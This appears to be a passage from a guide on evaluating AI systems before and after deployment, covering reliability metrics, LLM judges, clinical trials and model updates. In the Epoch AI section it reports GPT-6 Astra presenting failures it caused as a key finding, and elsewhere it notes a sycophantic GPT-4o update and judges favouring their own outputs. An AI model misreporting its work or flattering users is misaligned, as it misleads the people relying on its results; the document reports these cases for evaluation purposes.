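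With few runs, raising the observed success rate to the power k gives a biased estimate of pass^k, the probability that k runs all succeed. A better estimate is the share of all possible groups of k observed runs that contain only successes. If a model succeeded in four runs out of five, there are ten ways to choose three of the five, and four of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 40%, whereas 0.8³ gives 51%.

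### How reliable are AI agents?

The largest recent study of repeated runs is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The Princeton team borrowed four ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, and turned them into twelve metrics:

- consistency, whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same
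- robustness, whether performance holds up when someone rewords the instructions, a tool fails or the data arrive in another format
- predictability, whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 clean τ-bench tasks and on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve searching the web and handling files. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team also gave each agent five rewordings of the instructions and made its tools fail with a probability of 20%.

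The team scored consistency of outcome on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that fails once in five runs scores 0.36. Every model scored low on at least part of the testing, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task. Over 24 months, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

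The agents generally coped with broken tools but were still sensitive to rewording, although the best recent models had improved modestly. Handling rewording matters more to the heart clinic than handling broken tools, because its family doctors reword things every day and its blood-test system rarely fails.

The results on confidence were mixed. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their reported confidence was closer to how often they were right. To choose which letters a nurse should read, the clinic also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. A system that reports 90% confidence on every letter and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the clinic choose. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

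The team acknowledges that the study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and that a language model judged the safety violations. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also no longer the strongest. The team designed the reliability score to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that fails every time gets full marks for consistency of outcome, like the second model in the clinic's example, which always got the same ten letters wrong. A buyer should therefore read the score alongside accuracy. The team sent its findings to NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

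Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs should rise with its autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. This is the same reasoning that V&V 40 applies to model influence, though they reached it from a different branch of engineering.

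### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI tested models more directly, on jobs that its own employees do, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. Staff graded the results by hand against a rubric, a written list of what good work must contain, and held the models to the standard they expect of each other. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks. The two highest scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric on average.

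*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The models also tended to earn marks on the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word allowance so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic grader that checked for a completed experiment and a clearly stated finding might have passed this work.

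A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. A company that compared them only on the index would have had no reason to expect that gap. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the result also depended on whether the models were compared with employees or contractors.

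The test is biased against the models. Before the October round, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove every task a model masters, the models will keep failing whatever is left. The test also has only eleven tasks, all of them Epoch's own. A hospital can't use the scores, but it can copy the method by collecting real work, writing down beforehand what makes it acceptable, and having the people who normally check that work do the grading.

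In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework that organisations can use to tailor evaluations to a particular application and assess real-world outcomes.

### Grading answers that have no key

Exact matching against an answer key is the most common way to score a benchmark. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed used it for at least some questions. Exact matching can't grade a credit memo or a reply to a frightened patient, so evaluators use experts, other language models, or both for those tasks.

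A rubric makes experts more consistent by breaking a vague question ("Is this memo good?") into narrower ones ("Does it mention the overdraft?"). But averaging the items can obscure a disqualifying mistake. A memo that satisfies nine items out of ten but gets the company's income wrong should fail, so some items have to be compulsory.

Experts disagree even when they have a detailed checklist. In the review by Bean and colleagues, two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using several graders per answer, writing clearer instructions, and hiding from graders whether a person or a model wrote the text. Garcia and colleagues recommend similar safeguards, and note that the cost of experts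 makes large studies impractical.

An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, is much cheaper. It can mark 10,000 answers overnight and keep marking after the system goes into use. Garcia and colleagues list several known biases: a judge may favour an answer because of its position in a pair, because it is longer, or because the same model wrote it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured some of these biases. When they swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude did so in 24%. On clearer comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. Those judges are long out of date, but in Epoch's November test, models still preferred their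 own output to better work by people.

An evaluator can deal with the position bias by having the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that agree. Using a judge from another developer helps with self-preference, though models trained on similar text may still miss the same errors. The network's guide also recommends checking any automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. It warns that people may measure whatever a machine can score because automatic grading is convenient.

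### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Evaluators can also use the comparison with human judgements to correct the judge's results. Suppose the bank's underwriters grade 200 credit memos and find 160 acceptable and 40 unacceptable. An LLM judge grades the same memos without seeing the underwriters' grades. It passes 152 of the acceptable memos (a sensitivity of 95%) and rejects 20 of the unacceptable ones (a specificity of 50%).

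The bank then changes its prompt, and the judge passes 815 of the next 1,000 memos. If p is the true share of acceptable memos, then

raw pass rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity),

which rearranges to

p = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here p is (0.815 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.315 ÷ 0.45, or 70%. The judge passed 665 of 700 acceptable memos and 150 of 300 unacceptable ones. It therefore rejected only 18.5% of the memos, although 30% were unacceptable. Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

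The corrected figure is less precise than it looks because the bank estimated the specificity from only 40 unacceptable memos. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 35% to 65%, which alone would put the share of acceptable memos anywhere between 55% and 78%. To narrow the range, the underwriters would need to grade more unacceptable memos, and they may have to search for them because an ordinary sample contains mostly acceptable ones. They could instead grade 200 of the new memos themselves, which would give an interval of about 63% to 76%. A judge this poor is therefore hardly worth using for a single batch, though a better judge, or one that the bank uses every month, can be worth using.

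The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new memos as on the old. If the new prompt produces longer memos and the judge is biased toward longer memos, its specificity will fall and the corrected figure will be too high. The same problem can distort a comparison between systems. Suppose two systems each write 80% acceptable memos, and the judge passes half of the bad memos from its own developer's model but only a fifth of the rival's. If the judge's sensitivity is 95% for both, their raw pass rates will be 86% and 80%, a gap due entirely to the judge. The bank should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each system, and again after any substantial change. Published evaluations that validate their judge often report only a single agreement score. Bean and colleagues, for instance, used a language model to help screen papers and reported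 its F1 score, 84%, which combines two kinds of error and so isn't enough by itself for this correction.

### What each side could borrow

Benchmarks test language models in much the same way as black-box studies test fingerprint examiners. The main difference is that practitioners in banking, medicine and forensic science ask what a result will be used for and who may object to it. Model evaluators, however, can test faster and on a larger scale than practitioners in those fields ever could.

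| Field | What it asks for that model evaluation usually lacks | What model evaluation offers that the field usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | A reviewer with the standing to stop the model's use, comparison with what later happened, and monitoring after approval | Public tests that put the same questions to rival products |
| Medical devices | A stated intended use, pass marks set before the test, and patients and users like those the device will serve | A complete retest of each new version within days, on thousands of cases |
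| Forensic science | Separate rates for false positives and false negatives, a count of inconclusive answers, and test samples that resemble the case | Hundreds of repeats and rewordings of one case, which a human examiner would remember |

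## Do good test results hold when people work with the model?

A benchmark gives the model the whole question and scores its answer directly. In a workflow, a person usually decides what to tell the model and what to do with the reply. That person may leave out an important symptom, ignore good advice or accept bad advice, and none of this affects the model's benchmark score.

### Patients with a chatbot

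*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The team randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

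Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

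The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users hadn't told them enough. Of the 30 conversations the team read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in just 7 of those. Users then left about half of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models typically suggested two or three conditions per conversation. Only 34% of these suggestions were correct, and users weren't good at telling which. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

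Tests without real users would not have predicted these results. On some topics, the models scored above 80% on MedQA exam questions, while people using them scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When the team had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores barely correlated with real people's scores across scenarios. Trained actors, whom the FDA suggests using, might be more realistic, but an actor who has studied the case may describe it better than a worried patient would.

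The fairer comparison is between the people who used the models and the control group, since both groups started with the same information. Comparing those users with the models alone is a little unfair, because patients don't type out tidy case histories. The models date from 2024, and a newer one that asks better questions might recover much of what users leave out. The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine being ill, so they may have taken less care than real patients would.

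### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians know which symptoms matter, so they should lose less information than patients do. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult for its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As an officer fills in the patient's record, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal with reasons. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but can ignore.

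*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at Penda, which had randomly given about half of them the tool. Doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The raters found treatment errors in roughly 49% of visits with the tool and 57% of visits without it. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but since neither knew who had the tool, their disagreement is more likely to have hidden part of the difference than created it.

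The same model had much less effect in the first month, when treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could easily have been due to chance. Penda had also run the tool in the background for clinicians who couldn't see its output, a form of shadow deployment, so it could compare how often each group left a red warning unresolved. At first, both groups left one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and told clinicians with the tool how they compared with their peers, and the rate in that group fell to 20%. The drop can't be attributed to coaching alone, because engineers had also fixed a delay that made some warnings arrive too late to be useful. A benchmark score for GPT-4o would not have reflected either change.

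OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Treatment errors fell by 13% when doctors graded the visits, but by 21.5% when another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded them. GPT-4.1's grades may have been right, but they may also have favored the kind of care GPT-4o recommends. A hospital that relied only on those grades would have expected a much larger benefit than the doctors found.

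The study couldn't show that fewer recorded errors led to healthier patients, though they should eventually. In follow-up calls eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the call.

In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 patients. The main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which included missed diagnoses and return visits with the same symptoms. There were 102 failures among the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 among the 4,654 whose clinicians did not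 (2.0%).

After the team adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result reversed, and the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). This probably happened because patients were spread unevenly. One clinic, for example, contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it. Neither the original nor the adjusted result is clear evidence that the tool had an effect.

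The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Njeri, a clinical officer, told a reporter that the tool had helped her find a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed (Michigan Public, 2026). Finding one such defect matters a great deal, but it hardly changes a failure rate among thousands of patients. The team would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions.

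The trial also recorded how often clinicians followed the tool's advice. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision whether to follow it was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians had no extra incentives to use the tool, so the trial measured what they do when left to decide for themselves.

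The panel did rate the notes and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. But clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record, so a better record doesn't prove the patient got better care. The earlier study's error ratings have the same weakness, because the doctors rated the records without seeing the patients.

### Breast screening tested as a whole

Researchers don't have to predict how people will use a model if they randomly assign patients to one complete workflow or another, because the results then reflect how people used it. Swedish researchers did this with an AI system for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). In the standard workflow, two radiologists read each examination. In the new one, the AI system sorted examinations to be read by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

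Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported results for nearly 106,000 women. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93 women). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

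The researchers had decided in advance that the new workflow's rate could be at most 20% higher than the old one's. The whole confidence interval lies below 1.20, so the workflow narrowly passed. This rule is stricter than the one for IDx-DR, where only the estimate had to meet the threshold. The trial showed that the service could save radiologists' time without a large increase in missed cancers. It didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval also includes 1.

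Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is encouraging but harder to interpret, because screening can also raise sensitivity by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Finding those cancers doesn't reduce the number of interval cancers, which is a good reason to make that number the main outcome.

These results include the effects of radiologists trusting the AI system too much or too little, so a similar Swedish clinic doesn't need to know how well the system reads images alone. A clinic that has always used one radiologist per examination can't assume the same benefit. The method is also slow. The first women joined in April 2021 and the results came out in January 2026. In that time, the supplier of a general-purpose model would probably have replaced the model several times.

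### Hospitals used the Epic sepsis model before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, University of Michigan researchers noted when they evaluated the model that "no independent validations" had yet appeared.

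Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores Epic's model gave for 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

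Much of the gap came from the reference standard. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, which doesn't help patients whose doctors don't yet suspect it.

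Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, also quotes the company's argument that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The point about the 183 patients is fairer, because clinicians had not treated them in time and an alert might have helped. But the hospital would have had to respond to alerts for 38 patients to find each of them.

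Even a model with a poor score can be useful in a good workflow. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial run in 2019 with 598 patients in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital. For half of them, a sepsis flag appeared in the record and the software notified a pharmacist. MetroHealth confirms that the flag came from Epic's model. Patients in this half got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). Doctors didn't prescribe antibiotics more often.

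Tarabichi objected that other studies had tested the score "in isolation", Case Western Reserve University reported. The objection is good, but a single small trial can't establish how often the benefit would recur. It also can't separate the effect of the flag from that of a pharmacist following up on the antibiotics, so a hospital that installed only the flag would be using a workflow that the trial didn't test.

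Epic released a second version in 2022 with a new definition of sepsis that matched the international consensus, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Again, no one had yet published an outside validation across several health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues then tested the second version at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, much better than the first version's and in line with Epic's own figures.

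The new version still performed differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need a threshold score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would need 37. Even then, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients would have sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the false-alert burden looks worse if every 15-minute prediction is counted separately, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Nurses who get that many false alerts may well stop reading them.

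### Does a human reviewer lower the evidence required?

Having a person check a model's output justifies requiring less evidence only if someone has tested whether that person catches the model's errors. People who want to use a model often cite human review as a reason it needs less evidence. The Kenyan trial had no formal rules for stopping early if the tool proved effective. The stated reason was that the tool advised clinicians and didn't manage patients automatically. US law exempts some clinical software on similar grounds.

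One reason good test results may not hold is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it properly. A nurse with this bias may accept a wrong answer, or overlook an urgent letter because the system didn't flag it.

By contrast, the Kenyan clinicians ignored a lot of good advice. Fixing one of these problems can cause the other. Penda judged its coaching by how many red warnings clinicians left unresolved, but that number falls both when clinicians accept good advice and when they stop rejecting bad advice. An organisation that tracks such a number should also check how clinicians respond to incorrect warnings.

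Suppose a nurse at the heart clinic reads every letter after the model has labelled it. If e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the nurse corrects, and h is the share of its right answers that the nurse wrongly overturns, then

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × h.

The table applies this to 10,000 letters. The shares are assumptions chosen for illustration, with h fixed at 1%.

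| Model's errors | Share the nurse corrects | Errors left uncorrected | Right answers overturned | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 100 | 20% | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| 100 | 80% | 20 | 99 | 119 |

In the first row, the nurse removes most of the errors. The next two rows assume that the nurse corrects a smaller share as errors become rarer. This is plausible. The clinic gets about 50 letters a working day, so with an error rate of 10%, the nurse finds mistakes every day and has reason to keep looking. At 1%, there is about one mistake every two days, and nearly all the checking seems pointless. In laboratory searches, people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

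The model in the third row makes a tenth as many errors as the one in the first, but the number left uncorrected falls only from 200 to 80. If the nurse had stopped checking by the time the model's errors fell to 200, all 200 would get through, as many as with the first-row model. A clinic that upgrades its model and assumes the nurse will still catch 80% of errors would therefore overestimate the benefit.

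### When review makes the result worse

The last column of the table contains a less obvious problem. When the model makes 100 errors, the final total is 179 with an inattentive nurse and 119 with an attentive one, so the clinic would make fewer errors with no nurse at all. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × h.

If a model gets 1% of cases wrong and a nurse corrects 80% of those errors, the nurse's review improves accuracy only if it overturns fewer than about 0.8% of the model's right answers. Few people are that consistent. Even the fingerprint examiners changed about one decision in ten when retested, though mostly to "inconclusive".

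Real studies have also found that people working with a model can do worse than the model alone. Bean and colleagues cite one in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI system either way. In another, doctors who used a language model on diagnostic problems did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model. Neither result means that a hospital should remove its doctors, because the researchers had already gathered the information for those tests, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask and examine.

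Counting errors also gives every error the same weight, though some are worse than others. Changing a routine letter to urgent may waste an appointment, but if the nurse changes an urgent letter to routine, a patient may have a heart attack while waiting. The clinic could let the nurse upgrade letters freely but ask a cardiologist to approve any downgrade. The total number of errors might still rise, but most of the added ones would do little harm.

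Who decides first also matters. In the Kenyan clinics, the clinician made a decision and the model then checked it, so a wrong warning did harm only if it led the clinician to abandon a good decision. If the model misses an error in this arrangement, the patient is no worse off than without it, unless having the tool has made the clinician careless. Having the clinician decide first is a better reason to accept less evidence about the model than a promise that a busy nurse will check its answers.

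A clinic that wants to count the benefit of human review should measure c and h in its own workflow. It can estimate h fairly quickly because right answers are common, but estimating c takes much longer. With an error rate of 1%, a month's 1,000 letters contain about 10 errors, and if the nurse corrects 8 of them, the 95% interval for c runs from about 49% to 94%. The clinic could add invented letters with wrong labels, much as the Houston laboratory slips test cases into its examiners' work. Adding many at once would make errors common again and keep the nurse unusually alert, so the measured c would be too high. Airports avoid this problem by showing their baggage screeners fake images of weapons all the time, which keeps the screeners alert as well as testing them.

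## What happens to the evidence when the model changes?

The heart clinic's test results describe one version of a model, with one prompt, used by certain nurses on certain letters. When any of these changes, the results become evidence about a system the clinic no longer runs. They may still be good evidence about the new system if the change is small, but the clinic can't judge that until it knows about the change.

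### What can change after approval

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices covers three sources of change, according to Crowell & Moring: deliberate modifications, passive evolution of the model, and updates by the outside developer of an underlying model. As of November 2024, the FDA had not approved any device that keeps learning in use, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Health. Updates by outside developers, however, are routine. A clinic also has to consider changes in its own staff and patients.

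| What changes | Can the clinic see it? | Can the clinic freeze it? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model | Only if the supplier announces changes or names each version | For a limited time on a rented service, indefinitely with an open model on its own machines |
| The supplier's servers and safety filters | Rarely | Not on a rented service |
| The prompt | Yes | Yes |
| The retrieved documents, such as referral criteria | Yes, if it logs them | Yes, but the criteria will go out of date |
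| The tools, such as the blood-test search | Partly, because another department or company may run them | Partly |
| The users | It knows who they are, but not whether their habits have changed | No |
| The cases | Only if it monitors the letters | No, but it can send unfamiliar kinds to a nurse |

The prompt is the easiest part to freeze and the easiest to change carelessly. If a manager adds "when in doubt, answer urgent" after a complaint, the system may flag twice as many letters the next day, even though the supplier's model has not changed.

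### How much behaviour has changed between versions

The best-known measurements come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. On easy programming problems, the share of answers that passed an automatic test without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

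The main change in the June version of GPT-4 was that it put formatting marks around its code, so the test software couldn't run it. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but with the marks removed, the June version did better than the March version. A customer whose software expected plain code would still have had a broken product. The heart clinic would have the same problem if a more capable model wrote "Priority: urgent" where the clinic's software expects a single word.

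Suppliers' own tests don't always catch such changes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that its standard evaluations and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests it used to decide on the release measured flattery.

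A model can also get worse while its name and weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes server faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One fault sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to wrongly configured servers, and a later change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, and choosing a fixed model version did not protect customers from it.

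Newer models are usually more capable, but a workflow may depend on something that hasn't improved, such as how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Some of the newest models that the Princeton team tested on GAIA were worse at this. If the clinic uses the model's confidence to choose which letters a nurse reads, an upgrade could make the model more accurate, and the nurse could still get the wrong letters.

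### Pinning a version

Customers can avoid some unexpected changes by pinning, which means requesting a fixed version of a model by name. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered this to businesses, along with general names that switched automatically to each new version. A general name is convenient for a travel app, but if a clinic uses one, its supplier decides when the clinic has to revalidate.

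Pinning a version works only until the supplier retires it. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI gave programmers access to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, announced in April that it would end that access, and did so in July. Two or three months is enough time to test the new version on a set of old letters and run it in shadow deployment, but far too little to repeat anything like the Swedish breast-screening trial, which took almost five years.

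While the old version is still available, the clinic can run each of its test letters through it several times and save the answers. Otherwise it may have nothing to compare the new version with. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate version pinning and notice of changes with their suppliers. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds audit rights and contingency plans to these terms. A small clinic has little power to negotiate, so it may do better to buy from a company that has already secured these terms.

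### Agreeing on a change before making it

US device makers normally need a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes in advance, as part of a marketing application. Covington notes that such plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

A plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells software that finds diabetic eye disease in photographs from one camera and expects to add a second camera. In the description of modifications, the company states that it will retrain the software on photographs from the second camera and change nothing else. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect the photographs, retrain the software, test it and release the update, and sets the pass marks. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks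 of the change. Retraining might make the software worse on photographs from the first camera, so the protocol should require a test on those too. The company can use the plan to release the new version without another application, but only if that version passes.

This works because the company can describe the change before making it. Hall Render points out that generative systems may evolve in ways that are hard to specify in advance. A company that rents its model doesn't know what the supplier's next version will be like. UpDoc's plan requires every change to keep the dosing logic deterministic, which controls the calculator but offers little guidance on replacing a language model.

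Approving the tests and allowing any new model that passes them could miss new failures, because tests cover only the failures somebody thought of. A company that retrains the same software on extra photographs has some reason to expect untested behaviour to stay roughly the same, but much less reason to expect this of a different model. A plan that allows whole models to be replaced should therefore require tests nearly as broad as the original ones. The FDA hasn't decided how to treat such changes. Arnold & Porter reports that the options range from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change.

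### Testing a new version when outputs vary

An exact regression test, in which any changed answer counts as a failure, would reject even a language model that hadn't changed. Exact tests are still right for the deterministic parts of the workflow. The software must file every answer under the right patient and send every page to the model, and one failure in either task is enough to stop the release.

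For the model's answers, the clinic can set a margin, the largest loss of performance it will accept, and test whether the new version is worse by more than that. Suppose the clinic has 400 old letters that cardiologists judged urgent and decides beforehand that sensitivity may fall by at most 2 percentage points. It runs both versions five times on each letter and calculates the change in each letter's share of correct runs. If the average change is +0.5 points and the changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20 ÷ √400 = 1 point. The 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to +2.5 points, which is entirely above −2, so the new version passes.

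With only 100 letters, the same results would give an interval of about −3.5 to +4.5, and the new version would fail the margin test. A tester who checked only for a significant difference between the versions would have approved it, because that interval includes zero. Using too few letters makes approval easier under that test, whereas the margin test requires evidence that any loss is small. As with benchmark questions, extra runs can't make up for having too few letters.

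The clinic should also keep comparing new versions with the one it originally validated. If it compares each version only with the previous one, five updates that each reduce sensitivity by 2 points will all pass, even though the total loss is 10 points.

An average can also hide a change in which letters the model gets wrong. Suppose the old version always misread one hospital's template, so the clinic sent those letters straight to a nurse. A new version with the same accuracy might read that template well but misread another hospital's. The nurse would still be checking the first hospital's letters, and the new errors would reach patients. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Bansal and colleagues, found a similar effect in experiments where people learned when to trust an AI adviser. An update that made the adviser more accurate could make the team perform worse if it introduced errors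 where people had learned to trust it. Before the switch, the clinic should therefore list the letters that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and show them to the nurses.

### Watching the system in use

The FDA paper describes three kinds of monitoring. The first is periodic re-benchmarking, in which the manufacturer reruns its tests against preset thresholds. Hall Render explains that the assessment before sale could serve as the baseline, which would prevent the gradual loss from successive updates. In the second, independent clinicians regularly review a sample of real inputs and outputs. The third is drift detection, which looks for declining performance caused by changes in the patients, the data or the model. An earlier FDA request for comments described looking for drift in both inputs and outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical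 devices*.

These methods work best together. Suppose the clinic's system usually flags 180 letters in 1,000 and one month flags 250. Chance would normally move the total by only about 12, so something has changed, but the clinic can't tell what from the count alone. It can rerun the model on its stored letters. If the answers are the same as before, the model is probably fine and the new letters are different, perhaps because a practice with sicker patients has started referring them to the clinic. A cardiologist can then read a sample of the new letters to check whether the flags are right.

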